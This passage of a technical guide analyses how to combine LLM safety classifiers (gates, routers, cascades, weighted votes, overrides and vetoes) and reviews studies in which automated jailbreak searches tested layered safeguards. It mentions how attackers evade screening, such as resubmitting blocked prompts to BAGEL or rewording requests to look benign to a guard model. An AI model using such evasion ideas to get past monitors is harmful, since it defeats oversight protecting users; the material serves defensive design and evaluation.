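A document's length can make a classifier's score more or less reliable. A longer document contains more evidence, but some classifiers count related words as separate evidence and become overconfident on long texts. Bennett and colleagues gave a second-level classifier indicators such as length, together with the scores of four ordinary text classifiers, so that it could learn when to rely on each one. To keep the training scores realistic, they used cross-validation, so that each document's scores came from classifiers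 that hadn't trained on it. They found all four types of indicator useful, and none dominated.

*Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (2024) presents a similar idea as a formula, with weights that are functions of chosen features. If those functions are constant, the method reduces to ordinary stacking. The features that set the weights don't have to be ones the individual models used. In one of its illustrations, the models use lot size, crime rate and distance from a station, while the weights depend on location. For safety classifiers, the logistic version would be

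$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b(z) + \sum_i w_i(z)\,\ell_i$$

If most of the Welsh examples in the training data are attacks, a regression will fit a constant b(z) that counts Welsh itself as evidence of harm, which would lead the system to refuse ordinary Welsh speakers. An imbalance like this usually reflects how someone assembled the data. The operator should either correct b(z) for the real base rate in each language or use the same constant for all of them.

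### Learning a gate

A gate is a small model that reads each input and sets the classifiers' weights. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *AID*, trained one for content moderation. If classifier k gives input x a score of sₖ(x), the final score is

$$s(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,s_k(x), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{e^{-\theta_k^{\top}h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta_j^{\top}h(x)}}$$

Here h(x) is an embedding of the text and the θₖ are the numbers that the gate learns. The second formula, called a softmax, keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The classifiers themselves don't change. Training minimises

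$$(m_- + \sigma_-) - (m_+ - \sigma_+)$$

where m₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the final score on harmful training inputs, and m₋ and σ₋ are the same quantities on benign ones. A low loss means that even fairly high-scoring benign inputs fall below fairly low-scoring harmful ones. The final score ranks inputs but isn't a probability, so an operator would have to calibrate it before adding it to other evidence.

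Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia comments labelled for six kinds of toxicity and tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. They trained eight classifiers, one for each unsafe label, using only examples of that label. They then trained the gate on 2,000 labelled sentences for each task and tested it on 10,000 more. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one. The gate's AUC was 0.07 to 0.21 higher than the best single classifier's, with a median gain of 0.12.

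That is a large difference. On a mixture of toxic comments and offensive tweets, the gate had an AUC of 0.92 and the best single classifier had 0.77. In the normal model, these correspond to detecting 37% and 10% of unsafe inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the classifiers:

| Classifiers combined | Unsafe inputs | AUC with gate | Plain average | Best single classifier |
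|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained on unsafe text only | Hateful | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Eight trained on unsafe text only | Offensive | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eight trained on safe and unsafe text | Hateful | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Eight trained on safe and unsafe text | Offensive | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Eight trained on safe and unsafe text | Toxic or offensive | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| One weak, one strong | Toxic or offensive | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
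| Three public classifiers | Hateful | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With better classifiers, the gain nearly disappeared. On hateful and offensive tweets, the gate did worse than the classifier trained for the relevant label, which an operator could have chosen in advance. In the normal model, a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.91 reduces the share of unsafe inputs detected from 50% to 33%.

The pair with one weak and one strong classifier is the closest to the running example. A plain average of their scores had an AUC of 0.70, the same as the weak classifier alone, probably because the weak classifier's scores were on a larger scale and dominated the average. The gate avoided this problem, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than the strong classifier's.

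The large gains may also come from the gate acting as a classifier itself, which it can do because it takes the text's embedding as input and is trained on labels. Suppose that one classifier always returns 0 and another always returns 1. Neither is informative, but the final score equals the second one's weight, which is a logistic regression on the embedding. A real gate could use differences in the classifiers' average scores similarly.

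Comparing the gate with a classifier trained on the embeddings alone, and with fixed weights learned from the same 2,000 sentences, would help to settle this. Wang and colleagues made neither comparison. None of their combination baselines, such as the average and the maximum, uses labelled examples of the task.

### Testing AID's theory

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for a gate. Suppose harmful inputs are a mixture of K kinds, where πₖ is the share of kind k, pₖ(x) is the probability of input x among harmful inputs of that kind, and p₀(x) is its probability among benign ones. Their first theorem derives the score

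$$s_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\ln p_k(x) - \ln p_0(x), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x)}$$

The weight wₖ(x) is the probability that the input belongs to kind k, given that it is harmful. If the operator knew which kind of harm to test for, the best score would be the log likelihood ratio for that kind. The theorem's score is the estimate of this ratio with the smallest expected squared error.

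However, the operator has to decide whether the input is harmful at all. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Wang and colleagues themselves cite, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio for the whole mixture. This is the rule for classifiers that cover different harms, and it differs from the theorem's score by a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$s_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \ln\frac{\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(x)}{p_0(x)} + \sum_k w_k(x)\ln\frac{w_k(x)}{\pi_k}$$

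The extra term is zero when the input gives no information about which kind of harm it would be, and grows as the kind becomes clearer. It therefore raises the scores of inputs that are easy to categorise. Suppose two kinds of harm are equally common. One input has a likelihood ratio of 10 for each kind, and another has ratios of 16 and 0.01. Their mixture ratios are 10 and 8, so the first input is more likely to be harmful, but the theorem's scores are 2.30 and 2.77, which rank the second input higher.

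The extra term is at most ln K for K equally common kinds, or 2.1 for eight kinds, which limits the error. The practical evidence for the theory is also weak. When Wang and colleagues estimated these weights directly from the embeddings, the combination had an AUC of 0.51 on toxic comments, compared with 0.76 for a plain average. They attribute this to poor estimates of the probabilities. The trained gate did much better, but it learned its weights from the labels and didn't use this formula.

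Their second theorem gives a case with two very different harms in which the gated score's AUC approaches 1, while an equally weighted average does no better than guessing. The mixture likelihood ratio also succeeds in that case, with a fixed formula. The theorem is therefore a reason not to average scores for different harms, but avoiding the average doesn't by itself require a gate.

### Routing to a few members

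A router saves computation by running only some of the classifiers on each input. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system of nine classifiers. Each is a copy of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) fine-tuned on a different dataset of attacks and benign prompts.

The router is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicts which dataset a prompt most resembles from nine surface features, such as length, the shares of digits and capital letters, and the number of words common in computer code. BAGEL runs the member trained on that dataset and four others drawn at random, then averages their five probabilities. The member the router selects gets a weight of 0.2, and every other member gets 0.1 on average over the random draws, so being selected only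 doubles a member's influence.

On a test set of about 168,000 prompts, BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of benign prompts, for an F1 score of 0.92. Running all nine members with equal weights, which makes the router irrelevant, worked better, missing 8.0% of attacks and flagging 5.1% of benign prompts, for an F1 of 0.94. BAGEL is therefore evidence that routing can save about 45% of the computation with a modest loss of accuracy, but not that input-dependent weights detect more attacks than fixed ones.

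The router identified a prompt's dataset correctly about 81% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 55% of the time. Even perfect routing wouldn't have been enough, because the member trained on a prompt's own dataset, when used alone, flagged few benign prompts but missed many more attacks. The other members corrected many of those misses. Part of the problem may be that the team tuned the threshold for averaged scores.

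Recognising a dataset is also easier than recognising which classifier will be right. Datasets differ in formatting for reasons unrelated to danger, and real traffic isn't sorted into nine datasets. Attackers can easily change the length or capitalisation of a prompt. Because BAGEL picks four members at random, they could also resubmit a blocked prompt unchanged and hope that it picks more lenient ones.

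### Cascades as all-or-nothing weights

In a cascade with two classifiers, one has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0 on each input. In symbols, the two-threshold rule that Kramár and colleagues use for Gemini is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau_1 \\ v(x) & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

where s(x) is the probe's score, v(x) is the language model's verdict, and 1 means that the system flags the prompt.

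These weights depend on a score, but they don't count confidence twice. Suppose the two classifiers' errors are independent, let ℓ be the log likelihood ratio of the probe's score, and let L₊ and L₋ be the likelihood ratios of the language model's flag and pass. If the system should flag a prompt whenever the combined log ratio exceeds t, the language model can change the decision only when

$$t - \ln L_+ < \ell < t - \ln L_-$$

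Outside this band, the Bayes sum reaches the same decision whatever the language model returns, and inside it, the language model's verdict determines the decision. If the language model gives only a yes or a no, two thresholds therefore reproduce the Bayes decision exactly. If it returns a graded score, a cascade that discards the probe's score after deferring can lose information. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by pooling the two scores.

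On ordinary prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's likelihood ratios are about 300 for a flag and 0.09 for a pass. Its flag is much stronger evidence than its pass, so the ideal band extends 5.7 below t but only 2.4 above it. Kramár and colleagues first tried a symmetric band and then let both thresholds vary freely, which seems to have been the right choice given these figures.

The band of the probe's own likelihood ratios in which it defers should also depend on the topic. Under their error weights, the flagging threshold is 10 for ordinary traffic but 0.4 when the alternative is a harmless security question. With Flash's measured rates, and assuming independent errors, the band should run from about 1/30 to 110 on ordinary prompts and from about 1/16 to 4 on security questions.

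The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. On the test data, Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2.4% versus 8.7%) but more attacks that another model had rewritten as stories (42% versus 21%).

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts were deferred to Flash. If those prompts were of average length, deferring them would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending Flash every prompt. So either the one-fiftieth and 8% figures come from different settings, or the deferred prompts were much shorter than average.

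Past the best point, deferring more prompts to Flash increased the error, because its verdicts then replaced more reliable probe verdicts. Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did worse than those with Flash at every cost, even though those costs excluded Pro's reasoning.

The saving in computation is well supported, but the evidence for better accuracy is much weaker. The error bars for most settings overlap, and the team drew the cascade curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. This makes the lowest point look slightly too good, though the team considers it harmless because they varied only one parameter.

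### When the first classifier's confidence isn't enough

A cascade like this defers when the first classifier is uncertain, and it doesn't consider whether the second will do any better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second classifiers are right about input x, and let c be the cost of running the second, measured in errors. The system should defer if

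$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

Suppose the first classifier has a 60% chance of being right on prompt A and a 75% chance on prompt B, while the second has a 62% chance on A and a 97% chance on B. A rule based on the first classifier's confidence would send A to the second classifier first, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. Sending B instead would raise it by 22 points.

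Confidence alone is enough if it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two probabilities, as it does, for example, when the second classifier is equally reliable on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three cases in which confidence can fail: the second classifier is a specialist that is good at only some inputs, the labels are so noisy that neither classifier can predict them, or the traffic has changed so that the first classifier's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

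Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small extra model to predict the difference from past examples, because using the second classifier's own confidence would require running that classifier on every input. In their experiments, this worked much better than the first classifier's confidence alone in all three of the difficult cases, though confidence alone was highly competitive in many ordinary tasks.

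Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to guard models in *SafeRoute*. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the small model and the 8-billion-parameter version as the large one. They labelled a training example "hard" if the small model got it wrong and the large one got it right, then trained a router to predict that label from the small model's internal activations.

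On one test set, the small model had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. Perfect routing between them would have scored 0.81 while using the large model on only 5% of inputs. That score is an upper limit, since perfect routing requires knowing the right answers, but it shows that the small model was right on many inputs that the large one got wrong.

Across six test sets, the router identified hard examples with an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.35 for a rule that deferred whenever the small model's probability was between about 0.11 and 0.89. Lee and colleagues argue that even perfect calibration doesn't give a small model the information that the larger one has, and η₂ in the formula above supports this argument.

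Some of the router's advantage may come from how the comparison was set up, though. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence rule's average from 0.35 to 0.17, even though it doesn't change which inputs are the most uncertain. The whole drop must therefore come from keeping the same cut-off after the scores changed. A better cut-off might also have improved the original rule. On one of the six sets, the simple rule beat the router, by 0.42 to 0.35.

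### Overfitting

Weights that vary with the input can fit noise in many more ways than fixed weights can. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) warns that fitting separate weights for each subgroup leads to large variance. In the normal model, each subgroup then has an expected loss of about (k − 1)/m in squared separation, where m is the number of attacks in that subgroup alone.

In the two-language example, ten Welsh attacks would be enough to justify separate weights, because the expected loss is 0.1 and the better weights raise the squared separation from 1.2 to 4.25. But if an operator has five classifiers and 200 attacks, and learns separate weights for 40 combinations of language and topic, there are only five attacks in each group. The expected loss is then about 0.8 in every group, including those where the common weights were already right.

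*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) offers a compromise called partial pooling. It lets the weights differ between groups but pulls them towards shared values, and the data determine how strongly. An operator can do something similar in logistic stacking by applying the shrinkage penalty to each group's weights:

$$\text{total loss} + \lambda\sum_j\sum_i (w_{ij}-\bar w_i)^2$$

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of classifier i in group j, and w̄ᵢ is its shared weight. A group's weights can move far from the shared weights if it has many labelled attacks, and stay close to them if it has few. For a language with no labelled attacks, the system can use the shared weights until the operator collects some.

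## When should one classifier decide alone?

A cascade saves computation by letting one classifier decide many exchanges alone. If every classifier has already returned its verdict, ignoring the weaker ones saves no computation, and it is right only if no combination of their verdicts could change the best decision.

### One strong vote against several weak ones

The simplest case is a plain vote, for which *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) gives the best rule. Classifier i votes "harmful" or "benign" and is right with probability pᵢ, which is above 0.5 and the same for harmful and benign inputs. The votes are independent given the true label, half of all inputs are harmful, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

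A vote of "harmful" then has a likelihood ratio of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) and a vote of "benign" has the inverse, so adding the logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid H)}{P(\text{votes}\mid \text{not }H)} = \sum_{i\ \text{votes harmful}} w_i \;-\sum_{i\ \text{votes benign}} w_i, \qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The system should block when the weighted sum of the votes is positive. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that no other rule makes fewer errors. Each pattern of right and wrong votes has an opposite, with right and wrong swapped, and this rule gives the correct answer for the more probable of the two.

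The best classifier should decide alone when its weight exceeds the total weight of all the others. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. Three of the weaker classifiers have a total weight of 2.54, so they should not overrule the strong one even when they all disagree with it. Adding a fourth raises the total to 3.39, so the weaker classifiers should then overrule the strong one if they are unanimous.

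The fourth weak classifier adds little. Letting the four weak classifiers overrule the strong one when they all agree raises accuracy from 95% to 95.4%, while giving all five an equal vote lowers it to 90.3%. In this example, an operator loses far more accuracy by giving the weak classifiers too much weight than by ignoring them.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan explain in *Are Two Better than One?* that a simple majority of three voters beats the best member if any two of their weights add up to more than the third. For a majority vote to beat the 95% classifier alone, two equally good partners would each have to be right more than 81.3% of the time. If they are each right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 88.9% of the time.

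*Expert Rule versus Majority Rule* reports a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush of how often each voting rule is optimal. They drew the accuracies of five voters at random between 50% and 100%. Following the best voter alone was optimal in 19.9% of cases, and a simple majority in only 2.2%. The rule that was optimal most often, in 22.9% of cases, gave the best voter two votes, the next three one vote each and the weakest none. Real classifiers may not resemble these random groups, but the result is a reason not to give equal votes to classifiers of different accuracy.

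Shared errors strengthen the case for letting the best classifier decide alone. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* derives the best rule for combining correlated votes. Even a small correlation can change the decision. Suppose the four 70% classifiers usually vote independently but all return the same vote on a fraction c of inputs. When all four disagree with the strong classifier, they should overrule it only if they are more than 19 times as likely to be unanimously right as unanimously wrong. That ratio is 29.6 when c is zero and falls below 19 once c exceeds 1.7%, which in this model corresponds to an error correlation of 0.017. The language models in Kohli's panel had an average error correlation of 0.39 on one test.

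### When the accuracies are estimates

An operator has to estimate each classifier's accuracy from tests. If the strong classifier was right on 95 of 100 test inputs, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to a weight between 2.1 and 3.8. It has to be more than 92.7% accurate to outweigh three independent 70% classifiers. That threshold falls inside the interval, so 100 inputs aren't enough to determine whether it should decide alone.

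Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every set of unknown accuracies. They analyse two ways of setting weights from test results. The one for very small tests weights each classifier by its measured accuracy minus one half, which avoids infinite weights. The 95% classifier then gets 0.45 and each 70% classifier gets 0.20, so three weak classifiers can overrule the strong one. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on the test would get only 0.50. Berend and Kontorovich note that these cautious weights can't exploit a single highly competent expert.

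For larger tests, the measured accuracies go straight into the logarithm, so a classifier that made no errors in its test gets an infinite weight and decides every exchange alone. Twenty correct answers out of twenty would be enough for this to happen, so the operator should base the weight on a cautious estimate of the error rate, as with extreme scores.

### A flag and a pass can differ in strength

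Misuse screening rarely satisfies Nitzan and Paroush's assumptions. Harmful exchanges are rare, the two mistakes have different costs, and a classifier's detection rate is seldom equal to its accuracy on benign inputs. Engineers who combine the verdicts of several sensors have a more general rule. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, build on work by Chair and Varshney, in which an alarm and a silence from the same sensor have separate likelihood ratios. If dᵢ is the detection rate of classifier i and fᵢ is its false-positive rate, the system should block when

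$$\sum_{i\ \text{flags}}\ln\frac{d_i}{f_i}+\sum_{i\ \text{passes}}\ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i} \;>\; t, \qquad t=\ln\frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi M}$$

where π is the base rate, F the cost of a false refusal and M the cost of a missed harm. If π is one half, the costs are equal and every classifier is as accurate on harmful inputs as on benign ones, this reduces to the weighted vote.

The threshold alone can make a strong classifier's pass decisive but not its flag. Suppose that one exchange in 1,000 is harmful and a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, so that blocking requires a combined likelihood ratio above 10. A flag from the 95% classifier has a ratio of 19, but a single pass from a 70% classifier lowers the combined ratio to 8.1 (19 × 3/7), so the system should allow the exchange. If the 95% classifier passes the exchange and all three 70% classifiers flag it, the combined ratio is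 0.67, and the system should still allow it.

The difference is much greater for classifiers with lopsided error rates. Consider an exact-match rule that detects 30% of harmful inputs and raises one false alarm per million benign ones, and a broad screen that catches almost everything harmful but also flags a fifth of benign inputs:

| Classifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of a pass |
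|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | 30% | 0.0001% | 300,000 | 0.70 |
| 95% classifier | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
| Broad screen | 99.99% | 20% | 5 | 0.0001 |

When one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a match raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 99.7%, while the absence of a match lowers it only to 0.07%. A match should therefore normally settle the case, but its absence should have little effect on the decision. A single accuracy figure, or a single weight for both verdicts, would hide this difference. The operator also needs good evidence for the false-positive rate, and certifying a rate of one per million takes about three million benign inputs with no false alarms.

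### Overrides and vetoes

An override lets a flag from one classifier block an exchange whatever the others return. It is justified if the flag would still exceed the threshold when every other classifier passes the exchange:

$$\ln\frac{d_1}{f_1}+\sum_{j\neq 1}\ln\frac{1-d_j}{1-f_j} > t$$

A veto lets a pass from one classifier allow an exchange whatever the others return. It is justified if the evidence would stay below the threshold when every other classifier flags the exchange:

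$$\ln\frac{1-d_1}{1-f_1}+\sum_{j\neq 1}\ln\frac{d_j}{f_j} < t$$

A classifier that meets both conditions should decide alone. For classifiers that return graded scores, the operator tests the strong classifier's score on each exchange, replacing the other classifiers' terms with the lowest and highest log likelihood ratios their scores can have.

With a threshold ratio of 10, the exact-match rule should override four other classifiers that each pass the exchange with a ratio of 0.1, because 300,000 × 0.1⁴ is 30. A fifth independent pass would reduce the ratio to 3, and the formula would allow the exchange. That conclusion is doubtful if the operator adds material to the list because the other classifiers missed it. Their passes are then expected on listed items and are no evidence that the match is a mistake. The operator should measure the ratio of a pass among inputs that match the list.

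The broad screen should have a veto over two other classifiers whose flags each have a ratio of 90. If both flag an exchange that the screen has passed, the combined ratio is about 1. Three such flags would raise it to about 91, and the system should then block the exchange. A veto is riskier than an override when the system is under attack, because an attacker has to fool only the classifier that holds the veto. A mistaken override results in a false refusal.

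Many systems block whenever any one classifier flags, which in effect lets each classifier decide alone to block. If false alarms are independent, the system's false-positive rate is 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ), where fᵢ is the false-positive rate of classifier i. If false alarms overlap, the system's rate can be lower, but never lower than the highest individual rate.

Two classifiers with the same detection rate can have very different effects when added to a stronger one. Suppose the stronger classifier detects 90% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of benign ones, and that errors are independent. Adding the exact-match rule, which detects 30% of harmful inputs, raises detection to 93% and leaves the false-positive rate at 1%. Adding a weak classifier that also detects 30% of harmful inputs, but flags 5% of benign ones, raises detection to 93% and the false-positive rate to about 6%.

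This follows from the override condition. When the strong classifier passes an exchange and the weak one flags it, the combined likelihood ratio is only 0.6, which is mild evidence that the exchange is benign. When only the exact-match rule flags an exchange, the ratio is about 30,000. If the weak classifier also returns graded scores, the operator can let it override the strong classifier only when its score has a likelihood ratio above 100, because the combined ratio would then stay above 10 even with a pass from the strong classifier.

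Thomopoulos and colleagues prove a related limit for classifiers that report only yes or no. Two equally good, independent classifiers together can't detect more harmful inputs than either one alone at the same false-positive rate. Suppose each detects 95% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of benign ones. Blocking when either flags an input gives 99.75% detection and 9.75% false positives, while blocking only when both do gives 90.25% and 0.25%. Keeping false positives at 5% means blocking a random half of the inputs they disagree on, which brings detection back to 95%. With three such classifiers, blocking when at least two flag an input gives 99.3% detection and 0.7% false positives.

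Adding even a little information about confidence changes this. Thomopoulos and colleagues compared three versions of a system with four of these sensors:

| What each sensor sends | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdict | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| Its verdict and whether it is confident | 99.98% | 0.13% |
| Its raw measurement | 99.98% | 0.1% |

Adding one bit to the bare verdicts recovers nearly everything lost by using the verdicts alone, and lets two sensors outperform one. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed measurements. Thomopoulos and colleagues give no general guarantee for sensors of unequal quality, because the result depends on how far apart the sensors' error rates are.

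### A stack in which one safeguard did nearly all the blocking

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack that gives every safeguard an override. It protected two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. Five of its seven safeguards are safety classifiers: an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes in the protected model (one in an early layer and one in a middle layer), a filter that flags text to which the model assigns low probability, and a simple statistic for unusual tokens. The other two change how the model answers: a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer of the most common type (refusal or compliance).

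Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probes, the filter and the statistic to flag about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Their first attack was an automated search that rearranged the wording around each of 100 harmful requests, adapting to the safeguard it faced. They ran it three times, so most success rates are based on 300 attempts. In one run, they also gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts, which came from searches against each safeguard and against the unprotected model.

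The table shows the results for Vicuna. An attack succeeds if it gets past the safeguards and a language model grades the response as harmful. False refusals are the number of benign requests that went unanswered, out of 100 written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Protection | Blocked, of 800 shared prompts | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
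| None | – | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Unusual-token statistic | 7 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Refusal prompt | – | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Altered copies | – | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| All seven | – | 0.02 | – | 0.83 |
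| All except the guard | – | 0.57 | – | 0.82 |

Against the first attack, the guard model alone was about as good as the whole stack. The attack succeeded in nine of 300 attempts (3%) against the guard model and seven of 300 (2%) against the stack, a difference that chance can easily explain. The stack's six extra safeguards raised false refusals from 26% to 83%.

If attacks and these benign lookalikes were equally common, and the difference of two attempts were real, the other six safeguards would be worth adding only if a missed harm were about 85 times as bad as a false refusal. Some harms are that serious, but a difference of two attempts out of 300 is no basis for thinking that the safeguards prevent any of them.

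The 83% figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, because the benign prompts were unusually hard. On another set of 400 benign prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused 99.5% and the guard alone refused 35%. The model refused 16% even without protection.

The full stack also produced more false refusals than tests of the individual safeguards would predict. For 60 of the 100 matched prompts, at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23. The refusal prompt and the altered copies change what the model writes, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. The formula for accumulating false positives can't account for these extra refusals because it assumes that classifiers judge an exchange without changing it.

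Testing the safeguards separately also overestimated their combined protection. On 47% of attempts, the attack beat every one of the six weaker safeguards when each was tested separately, but it beat the six working together on 57%. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five helped a little, but the combination had a false refusal rate of 82%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and none let through fewer attacks than its better member alone.

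Results for Llama-2 were similar, but there was less of an effect to measure because the model already refused many prompts without protection. The first attack succeeded on 15% of attempts against the unprotected model, on 1% with the guard, and on none of 300 with the full stack. The full stack also refused every benign prompt, though the unprotected model had already refused half of the matched benign prompts.

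The weaker classifiers blocked much more on this model, but their block rates were a poor measure of protection. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The attacks that got past it were almost exactly those that worked on the unprotected model. The unusual-token statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but those included many that would have worked.

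### What overlapping failures can show

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how often pairs of safeguards failed on the same requests. The correlations among the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, mostly because the model answers some requests more readily than others. When they ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly above that level, so these correlations are not good evidence of shared weaknesses.

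An operator can't use these figures to determine which safeguard is redundant, because the attacks adapted to each safeguard separately, so the safeguards judged different prompts. When all of them judged the same prompts, four of the five classifiers hardly ever changed the outcome on Vicuna. A classifier that almost never flags anything has the same failures as no protection, whatever method it uses.

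The automated grading adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers checked 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, and found harmful content in 494, while the automated grader found it in 402. Errors like these could change the ranking of the weaker safeguards, but not the conclusion that the guard stopped nearly all of the first attack.

### The reversal under a second attack

In the second attack, a language model read each reply and then rewrote its own request. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. It succeeded less often against almost everything, but its success rate against the guard was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the first attack. Fifty-five attempts got past the guard only with the second attack, and 6 only with the first. A larger budget can't explain this, since the second attack tried far fewer prompts. According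 to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard classified the first attack's wording as a jailbreak, whereas the second attack made the request itself look benign.

They add that the guard isn't useless, since 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed. But 78% also failed against the unprotected model, so there is little reason to credit the guard with most of those failures. The comparison isn't exact, because each search adapted to the protection it faced.

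The guard's likelihood ratios show why it should no longer decide alone. It flagged between 18 and 26 of the 100 matched benign prompts, since some of the 26 refusals may have been the model's own. It blocked 96% of prompts from the first attack, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. For the second attack the ratio was at least 0.23, which could easily be too high to justify a veto that the first test supported.

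The refusal prompt, by contrast, made no difference to the first attack but reduced the second attack's success rate to 7%, from 22% without protection. An operator who had run only the first test would have removed the prompt as useless.

Both protected models are small and old, and the attacks were single prompts rather than long conversations, so we can't use these results to estimate how often a modern guard model would fail. But they do show that testing with one attack method, however many prompts it generates, isn't enough to justify letting one classifier decide alone.

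### When a weak classifier is worth keeping

The potential benefit of a second classifier is limited by what gets past the first. Let a be the share of attacks that succeed against the first classifier, and q the share of those that would also succeed against the second. If each exchange reaches both classifiers unchanged and either can block it, adding the second reduces attack success by

$$a\,(1-q)$$

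Against the first attack on Vicuna, a was 0.03, so even a perfect addition to the guard could have prevented only 3% of attempts from succeeding. Against the second attack, a was 0.19, so a perfect addition could have prevented 19%. q matters just as much, and the classifier's overall detection rate doesn't determine it.

The addition is worth its false alarms if

$$\frac{\text{extra share of attacks stopped}}{\text{extra share of benign exchanges refused}} > \frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi M}$$

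The left side is the likelihood ratio of the new classifier's flag on exchanges that all the others pass. This is therefore the override condition again, without the assumption of independence. The exact-match rule easily meets this condition, even though it misses 70% of harmful inputs. The refusal prompt might have stopped some of the second attack's successes against the guard, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test the two together. Used alone, the refusal prompt raised false refusals on the matched prompts from 8% to 39%.

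If adding a classifier doesn't increase refusals of benign exchanges, any additional attack it stops is a gain. The improbable-text filter and the unusual-token statistic blocked none of the 100 matched benign prompts. The filter stopped none of the first attack's fluent prompts, but it blocked every prompt in a test where the attacker appended the same machine-generated text to each request. The guard blocked 98% of the prompts with appended text, so the filter could add at most 2 percentage points there. Its main advantage would be avoiding the need to run the much larger guard model on those prompts.

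A classifier that fails the override condition can still be useful. If it returns graded scores, pooling them with a suitable weight can improve decisions on exchanges where the strong classifier's score is close to the threshold. When only the weak classifier flags an exchange, the system can also run a closer check instead of blocking, which makes a false alarm much less harmful. If the strong classifier detects 90% of harmful inputs and the weak one flags 5% of benign inputs, this would send about 5% of benign traffic to the closer check. That is worthwhile only if the check can recognise what the strong classifier missed.

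## How can an ensemble survive the failure of its strongest classifier?

The case for letting one classifier decide alone rests on test results, but that classifier's likelihood ratios can change after testing. Real inputs may stop resembling the test set, the most extreme scores may be less reliable than the rest, or attackers may learn what the classifier misses. An ensemble that relies heavily on one member therefore needs a way to limit the damage from that member's errors.

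### How a strong classifier loses its standing

Kramár and colleagues found a severe case of shifted inputs when they tested their cyberattack probes on very long prompts. One probe, an attention probe, scores every token and averages the scores with learned weights. After training on short prompts, it missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones, in which a harmful request came before, after or between large blocks of code.

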